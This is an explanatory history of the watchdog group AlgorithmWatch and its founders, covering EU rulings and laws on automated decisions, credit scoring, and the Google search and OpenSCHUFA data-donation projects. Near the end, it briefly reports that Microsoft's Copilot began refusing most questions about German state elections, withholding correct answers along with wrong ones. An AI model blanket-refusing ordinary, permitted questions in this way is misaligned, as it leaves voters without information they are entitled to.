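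Spielkamp argued against concentrating oversight in one body when he discussed a digital agency proposed by Heiko Maas, a former German justice minister. The financial regulator BaFin already checked high-frequency trading, he said, and Germany had a system for approving medical technology. He saw no reason to hand this work to an agency that knew nothing about either field.

His own complaint about SCHUFA's inspectors weakens his case, because it shows that an existing authority can have full access and still not understand what it is inspecting. A shared technical body could supply the missing skills while the sector regulators kept their powers. Someone would still have to take responsibility for the police forecast, which financial and medical regulators don't cover.

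The AI Act now combines elements of both approaches. According to Orrick, the EU's AI Office alone supervises certain systems, including those built into the largest online platforms. The European Commission can limit the Act's duties where sector law already contains equivalent ones.

### What the law required by late 2026

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that significantly affect them and are based "solely" on automated processing. In Spielkamp's loan example, an employee who merely confirms a refusal because a score of 96.8 is below the cut-off of 97 has technically made the decision. He feared that the rule would not apply in such cases, though he expected the courts to decide its scope.

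They did so in a case about SCHUFA. A woman identified as OQ had been refused a loan and wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The company described its methods in broad terms but withheld the factors and weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The CJEU (2023), the EU court that had ruled on the Bulgarian meters, rejected this defence. It held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was poor. The CJEU reasoned that if scoring did not count as a decision, the applicant might get no explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have to give one and the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated.

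The ruling covers Spielkamp's example if the 96.8 comes from an outside agency and the bank nearly always follows such scores. If the bank calculates the score itself, the ruling does not settle the matter, because it relies on three parties being involved. The answer would then depend on whether the employee really reconsiders the application. European data protection authorities had already said in their guidelines that a token human gesture is not enough.

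The CJEU considered what an explanation should contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The scoring company told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other scores for comparison, so that she could retrace the result.

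The CJEU instead required the explanation to be intelligible, ruling that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is concise enough. The company must explain which data it used and how, and showing how different data would have changed the result may be enough. In the loan example, the bank might tell the applicant that with one fewer late payment she would have scored 97.1.

Most people would find that more useful than a formula, but it is harder to check. The Vienna court suspected that the customer had received wrong information, since it suggested she was creditworthy when the real assessment had found the opposite. The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a partial remedy. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the material to an authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

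Both rulings concern the second item on the list, the logic of an individual decision. They let an applicant challenge her own score but do not require anyone to investigate whether the scores disadvantage her whole neighbourhood.

The AI Act will go further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Public bodies and lenders that use such systems will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, including which groups the system is likely to affect. The high-risk category includes credit assessment and some police uses. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Orrick notes that stand-alone systems on the market before the first date will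 be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

Even then, the working paper's example, software that ranks streets by crime statistics, does not clearly fall under any of the Act's entries on policing. Those entries are about assessing people, for example their risk of reoffending.

The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is the EU law that deals most directly with collective harm. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms and search engines to study "systemic risks", for example to elections or public health. These platforms are the private societal frames that Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp had in mind. AlgorithmWatch had campaigned for such access. According to Bruns, in 2021 it used a browser plug-in to collect data from volunteers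 on how Facebook ranked political posts, and stopped after Facebook threatened legal action. When it later tried out Article 40, it ran into considerable bureaucratic hurdles. Article 40 also gives no access to data held by banks or police forces.

### Deciding how much freedom to give up

The fifth claim doesn't specify who "we" are, and its verb differs between the German and English versions. The German verb, which means "transfer", suits those who adopt ADM, such as a bank that gives software some of its own discretion. The English verb, "preempt", suits the people ADM judges, such as an applicant to that bank, who transfers nothing and finds her options already narrowed.

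Crime prediction is the clearest example of preemption. Zweig spoke of "algorithmische Sippenhaftung", or algorithmic guilt by kinship. A 70% risk score means that of 100 people just like the defendant, 70 will reoffend. A defendant who goes to prison because of that score can never prove that he was one of the other 30. In his interview with Sterniczky, Spielkamp quoted the writer Lee Konstantinou, who called the tyranny of algorithms "nothing more than the tyranny of the past over the present".

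Spielkamp doubted that countries would ever agree on how much a person's past should count. In Germany, he said, the media may generally not identify people who have served their sentence, even for murder, whereas in Britain a conviction that led to more than four years in prison never becomes spent. If he is right, the "we" in the fifth claim must refer to a particular political community.

The GDPR leaves part of the choice to individuals by permitting fully automated decisions when the person explicitly consents or when the decision is necessary for a contract. That resembles the German "transfer", though someone who urgently needs a loan has little freedom to refuse. The GDPR also permits such decisions where national or EU law authorises them with suitable safeguards, so a legislature can choose for everyone.

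EU legislators have decided not to give up any freedom to AI systems that rely solely on a profile of a person or an assessment of their personality to predict whether they will commit a crime. The AI Act has banned these systems since February 2025. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

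## The early agenda and Jaume-Palasí's departure

Most of the laws that now govern ADM did not exist when AlgorithmWatch launched in May 2016. In the manifesto, the founders told democratic societies what to do about ADM. In the mission statement, AlgorithmWatch took on four tasks of its own:

- watch: analyse how ADM affects human behaviour and point out ethical conflicts;
- explain: describe complex ADM processes to the general public;
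- network: link experts on ADM from different cultures and disciplines;
- engage: help develop ideas and strategies for making ADM intelligible.

After the public launch at re:publica, Spielkamp took the project to meetings on internet governance. On 10 June 2016 he ran the workshop at EuroDIG, the European meeting where Jaume-Palasí was the reporter. In the EuroDIG transcript, he introduces her as a co-founder and calls AlgorithmWatch "not an organisation yet", just an initiative by four people. He also says he made the failed application for the predictive policing grant a year earlier with two colleagues, one who worked on data and a professor who studied networks. This matches his 2018 account and makes it more likely that Jaume-Palasí joined after the application.

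Spielkamp also told the workshop why "human-defined" appears twice in the founders' definition of ADM. They had debated leaving it out, since people obviously design such procedures, but kept it to stress how much influence people have over the result.

In December, Spielkamp spoke at the Internet Governance Forum in Guadalajara, Mexico. *Holding algorithms accountable to protect fundamental rights* (Spielkamp, 2016), his slides for the talk, listed five ways to investigate algorithms: journalism, computer science, law, advocacy and philosophy. The role of philosophy was to analyse ethical problems and develop criteria and norms for judging ADM. Philosophy was Jaume-Palasí's field, though the slides do not say who would do this work.

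His main example at both meetings was a statistical model that New York City had used since 2007 to score about 15% of its teachers. The model was supposed to isolate what each teacher contributed to pupils' learning. Journalists obtained the scores through a freedom of information request, and a teacher's scores in different classes had a correlation of only 24%. If this means a coefficient of 0.24, the score from one class accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores from another. A measure of teaching ability should be far more stable than that, and the problem could be found without seeing the model's code.

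Spielkamp told the EuroDIG workshop that making Google's search algorithm completely transparent was not even a meaningful goal. An alternative was reverse engineering, which means varying a black box's inputs and observing its outputs. AlgorithmWatch's two best-known early projects relied on volunteers to supply the observations.

### The Google search study

In 2017, AlgorithmWatch studied whether Google showed different users different search results before Germany's federal election. Many people feared a "filter bubble", in which a personalised service mostly shows users what fits their existing views. Volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched for a fixed set of topics every few hours and sent the results to AlgorithmWatch. According to Bruns, several of Germany's state media authorities supported the project.

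AlgorithmWatch needed a partner with enough readers to recruit volunteers, so it approached Der Spiegel. In *Algorithms in the Spotlight*, Elmer describes the collaboration from the magazine's side and reports around 4,400 participants and almost six million search results. Bruns's notes on Spielkamp's keynote give 1,500 participants and some 8 million datasets. One count may include everyone who installed the plug-in and the other only those whose data entered the analysis, but neither source explains its figures. Both report that the study found little sign of personalisation.

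The design was good at isolating personalisation. Every browser sent the same queries, so any difference in results had to come from something else, such as the user's location or search history. But Bruns notes that the search terms were very generic and may not have reflected how people search. People who type a party's name may get much the same list as everyone else, but the plug-in could not detect whether two people who ask loaded questions about immigration see very different pages because they worded their questions differently.

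The volunteers were also too similar to one another. If Google adapts results to age or education, people of similar age and education will receive similar results even when personalisation is heavy. Bruns writes that a permanent, representative panel would have been a desirable next step.

Even with a perfect sample, the study would not have tested the manifesto's first claim, that ADM is never neutral. If a search engine had favoured one party in the same way for every user, the study would have found no personalisation.

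### OpenSCHUFA

Early in 2018, AlgorithmWatch and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, began investigating SCHUFA's credit scores through a project called OpenSCHUFA. They asked people to request their own SCHUFA reports and donate them. According to the project's crowdfunding page on Startnext, volunteers would upload a scan or photo of their report, and software would convert it into data. The organisers would also ask for details such as age, gender, country of birth, income and postcode. With enough reports, they hoped to work out how the score depended on the data.

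Spielkamp told Odenthal in October 2018 that more than 1,800 people had contributed nearly €44,000. Volunteers had uploaded about 2,900 reports by then. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2018) later counted more than 30,000 requests to SCHUFA and just over 3,000 donated reports, so about nine in ten requests did not lead to a donation.

Data journalists at Spiegel Online and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed the anonymised reports and published their results in November 2018. They found that:

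- some people had poor scores although SCHUFA held no negative information about them, such as an unpaid debt;
- SCHUFA held at most three pieces of information on almost a quarter of the people in the sample;
- older people, women and people who seldom moved tended to score better;
- the same person could have different scores depending on which version of the formula a bank or phone company used.

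A credit score is a prediction, and someone who has never missed a payment may still be likely to miss one. Bad scores for people without debts or defaults therefore do not show that the scoring procedure is "broken", as the Open Knowledge Foundation claimed they did. OpenSCHUFA could not test the predictions because it had no data on who later repaid. ProPublica tested predictions about defendants by checking which of them the police arrested again.

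The banking trade journal bank und markt made a related objection to the finding about young men. Its article *Neue Diskussion um die Schufa-Scores* (2018) argued that young men are more often over-indebted, according to every set of debtor statistics. It added that if SCHUFA needed a hundred pieces of information to issue a score, young people just starting out might get no credit at all. These are reasonable defences of the score's accuracy, but they do not show that it is fair to a careful young man who is penalised for what others of his age and sex have done.

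The differences between versions are harder to defend. According to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, one person's scores under versions 2 and 3 differed by up to 10 per cent. AlgorithmWatch took this as a sign that SCHUFA thought version 2 needed improvement, although clients were apparently still using it. An applicant's prospects could therefore depend on whether the lender had updated its software. Donated reports are enough to show this without repayment data, because the comparison is between two scores for the same person.

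SCHUFA pointed out that the sample covered only 0.0042% of the 67.5 million people in its files. That is about 2,800 people, and a random sample of that size would estimate a simple proportion to within about two percentage points, however large the population. But this sample was not random. Spielkamp thought it contained too many well-off people without bad scores, while *bank und markt* suspected it contained too many people with mediocre scores and a grievance. If the critics and the organisers could not agree on the direction of the bias, nobody could safely correct for it.

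To decipher the formula, the organisers needed a varied sample more than a representative one. If almost nobody in the sample has defaulted on a loan, the data cannot show how much a default lowers the score. They had planned to fill such gaps by appealing to particular groups, but in May 2018 the GDPR, which was supposed to give people more insight into their data, began to apply. The Open Knowledge Foundation reported that SCHUFA then gave people much less information than before, and that the foundation could not use reports issued after that date.

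The project had not cracked the formula when the results appeared, and there is no sign that it did so later. It had more success in drawing attention to the issue. Elmer reports that the minister for consumer protection called for people to know which factors affect their score and how much each one counts. A document of the Bundestag, the German parliament, also cites the findings. But when OpenSCHUFA was nominated for the 2019 Grimme Online Award, AlgorithmWatch conceded in *OpenSCHUFA is nominated for the Grimme Online Award* that the problems with credit scoring remained. Applicants gained more from the 2023 European court ruling on SCHUFA than from the project.

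No source describes a personal role for Jaume-Palasí in the Google study. AlgorithmWatch's OpenSCHUFA credits (2019) name Matzat as the person who had the idea and led the project. Jaume-Palasí is among the last contributors listed, with no description of her role. She also helped with official work on credit scoring, the subject of OpenSCHUFA. Germany's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs (SVRV) thanked her, as a representative of AlgorithmWatch, in its 2018 report *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring*.

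### Recognition and departure

By 2017, Jaume-Palasí and Spielkamp were AlgorithmWatch's two executive directors. That September she lectured at the summer academy of Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority. The lecture's title, *Technikneutrale Ethik* (Jaume-Palasí, 2017), translates in full as "Technology-neutral ethics: why data protection falls so short" and echoes the working paper she had written with Spielkamp. Spain's government appointed her that year to an expert council on artificial intelligence and data policy.

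AlgorithmWatch received the Theodor Heuss Medal in Stuttgart on 16 June 2018. The Theodor Heuss Foundation, named after West Germany's first president, gives awards for civic engagement and courage. That year's theme was "programmed freedom", and two youth projects also received medals. AlgorithmWatch (2018) reported that the foundation honoured it for "a differentiated consideration of algorithms" and for trying to make complex data processing comprehensible enough for democratic control. The second reason is close to the manifesto's third claim.

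Later biographies sometimes present the medal as Jaume-Palasí's own. In the English version of her 2019 re:publica speaker biography, she receives it for "her contribution". The German version uses *ihren*, which can mean "her" or "their". The citation from the foundation that awarded the medal names only the organisation, but the German Research Foundation (DFG) credits both the project and its initiators in *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award*.

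In the same month, AlgorithmWatch joined the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission had chosen 52 members from 500 applications to advise it on policy and draft ethical guidelines. AlgorithmWatch held its seat as an institution, and Jaume-Palasí represented it. The group first met on 27 June. According to a note later added to AlgorithmWatch's announcement, the organisation has not been a member since October 2018.

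On 12 November, Jaume-Palasí took part in a session at the Internet Governance Forum in Paris. In the transcript, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018* (2018), the moderator introduces her as the founder of AlgorithmWatch who "has also now started a project named Ethical Tech Society", but does not say that she had left AlgorithmWatch. The session's web page, the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2018 WS #98 Who is in charge?* (2018), lists her as AlgorithmWatch's executive director in the programme but under The Ethical Tech Society in the session report. The report is the better source because its writer knew how many people had attended, and so must have finished it after the session.

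Jaume-Palasí therefore probably left between late June and mid-November 2018. No public statement by her or AlgorithmWatch explains why, so the reasons are unknown.

It is unclear whether Jaume-Palasí left AlgorithmWatch before or after it left the EU expert group, so the two departures may be unrelated. The Commission had selected the organisation, which might have sent someone else in her place. An undated profile by Cyber Valley, a German AI research network, describes her as head of The Ethical Tech Society and a member of the EU group. Either she kept a seat in her own right for some time or the profile was out of date. By September 2020 she was a "former member" of the group, according to Ars Electronica's *Key Note* (2020).

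### From algorithms to infrastructure

The Ethical Tech Society is a non-profit organisation with aims very similar to AlgorithmWatch's. According to Jaume-Palasí's 2017 lecture biography, AlgorithmWatch aims to look at algorithmic processes of automation and classify them by their relevance to society. According to her 2019 re:publica biography, The Ethical Tech Society aims to research automation and digitisation and classify them "normatively" by their relevance to society. The new organisation covered more than algorithms, and its description openly included judging technology by ethical or social norms.

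In 2019 she published an article in the journal *Social Research*, "Why we are failing to understand the societal impact of artificial intelligence", which Syracuse University lists in a bibliography. She set out her own view of that impact in a Spanish interview, CIDOB's *Conversación con Lorena Jaume-Palasí* (2021), for the yearbook of a Barcelona think tank. Her argument there runs roughly as follows:

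1. Digital technology is infrastructure, like a motorway. It determines which services are possible and who can reach them.
2. Infrastructure affects people collectively, and no individual can control it.
3. Algorithms work with statistical profiles, fitting each person into a group, whereas European law is built around individual rights.
4. Democracies therefore need better ways to regulate technology for the common good, as well as protection for individuals.

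The manifesto has no counterpart to the first three steps. It focuses on who made an ADM process and whether people can understand it, questions that suit a single system such as a credit score. Jaume-Palasí was asking what kind of society a network of such systems creates. The change began before her departure, since the 2017 working paper already treated search engines and Facebook as societal frames and described harm to groups.

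Biometric identification shows what the newer question adds. In the Oxfam podcast *Inequality + Discrimination with Lorena Jaume-Palasi* (Steglich, 2023), Jaume-Palasí pointed out that people do most everyday things without identifying themselves. If payments, travel and medical services all begin to require a face scan, people will lose the ability to move about anonymously, even if each scan is accurate, lawful and easy to explain. Inspecting any one scanner would not reveal this loss.

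She also argued that statistics cannot really identify individuals, because it deals in probabilities and categories. This is too strong as a general claim, since a probability can be high enough to leave no reasonable doubt, but it is more convincing when the database is very large. If a system wrongly matches two faces once in a million comparisons, a search for one face among 300 million would still produce about 300 false matches, and someone would have to use other information to rule them out. Jaume-Palasí calls this contextualisation and says only people can do it.

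Jaume-Palasí later extended the manifesto's first claim from algorithms to legislation. In the CIDOB interview, she said that laws aren't neutral either, because no legislator can step outside their own circumstances. This complicates the fourth claim, which treats regulation as part of the remedy, but doesn't refute it. Voters have more power over a law than most loan applicants have over a scoring formula, because they can see who passed the law and press for its repeal.

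On intelligibility, she said that transparency is not enough and that it is hardly ethical to make users judge complicated terms for themselves, for instance through privacy consents. The founders had called intelligibility necessary for democratic control, not sufficient, so her position differs from theirs in emphasis but is compatible with it.

She departed more clearly from the working paper on the value of information. In 2017 she and Spielkamp claimed that people act more justly the more they know. In the podcast, she said that collecting more data about black Americans would not make a system treat them equally, and would probably make discrimination worse in a country that already imprisons them in large numbers. Her later view is more convincing because what people do with information depends on their aims and on the institutions they work for.

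She also had doubts about accountability, the central concept in AlgorithmWatch's work. At the Paris session she said that it made good sense as an ethical idea but was problematic in law. She argued that the concept came from the private sector and meant different things in different legal cultures. She found it "weird" for the law to make organisations prove in advance that they had done nothing wrong. Her objection is weaker where the organisation holds all the evidence, as SCHUFA did. Drug companies have to show that a medicine is safe before they sell it, and few people consider that unfair.

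### AlgorithmWatch after 2018

AlgorithmWatch continued to collect data from volunteers. Bruns describes a later project that found that Instagram's algorithm favoured photos of more scantily clad users. Facebook, which owned Instagram, denied this. Facebook's legal threat ended the 2021 study of political posts, but AlgorithmWatch had already gathered the data it needed. More than 6,000 people signed AlgorithmWatch's open letter about Facebook's conduct.

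By then the organisation was also campaigning for a legal right to data, which would make such projects less dependent on volunteers. It wrote proposals for the Digital Services Act, and Bruns writes that EU leaders adopted many of them. In his account of the 2025 keynote, he describes this as part of AlgorithmWatch's wider shift from doing its own data audits to arguing for reliable access to data.

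The experience of 2017 and 2018 helps explain the change. Volunteers are seldom representative, and a company can cut off the supply of data, as happened with SCHUFA's reports. Legal access could solve both problems, but it leaves researchers dependent on regulators and the companies' cooperation. Spielkamp argued that data donations would still be needed because access under the Act would remain limited even in the best conditions.

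AlgorithmWatch has also studied generative AI. In 2024 it and its partners systematically asked chatbots about German state elections. Microsoft's Copilot then changed its behaviour, mostly by refusing to answer such questions, which kept both wrong and correct answers from voters.

In 2025 AlgorithmWatch joined media and journalists' associations in a legal complaint about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. The complainants feared that fewer people would click through to news sites. They objected to the lack of a full assessment of the summaries' risks, not to the summaries themselves. AlgorithmWatch had also looked at Google in 2017, when it asked whether the search engine showed different voters different links.
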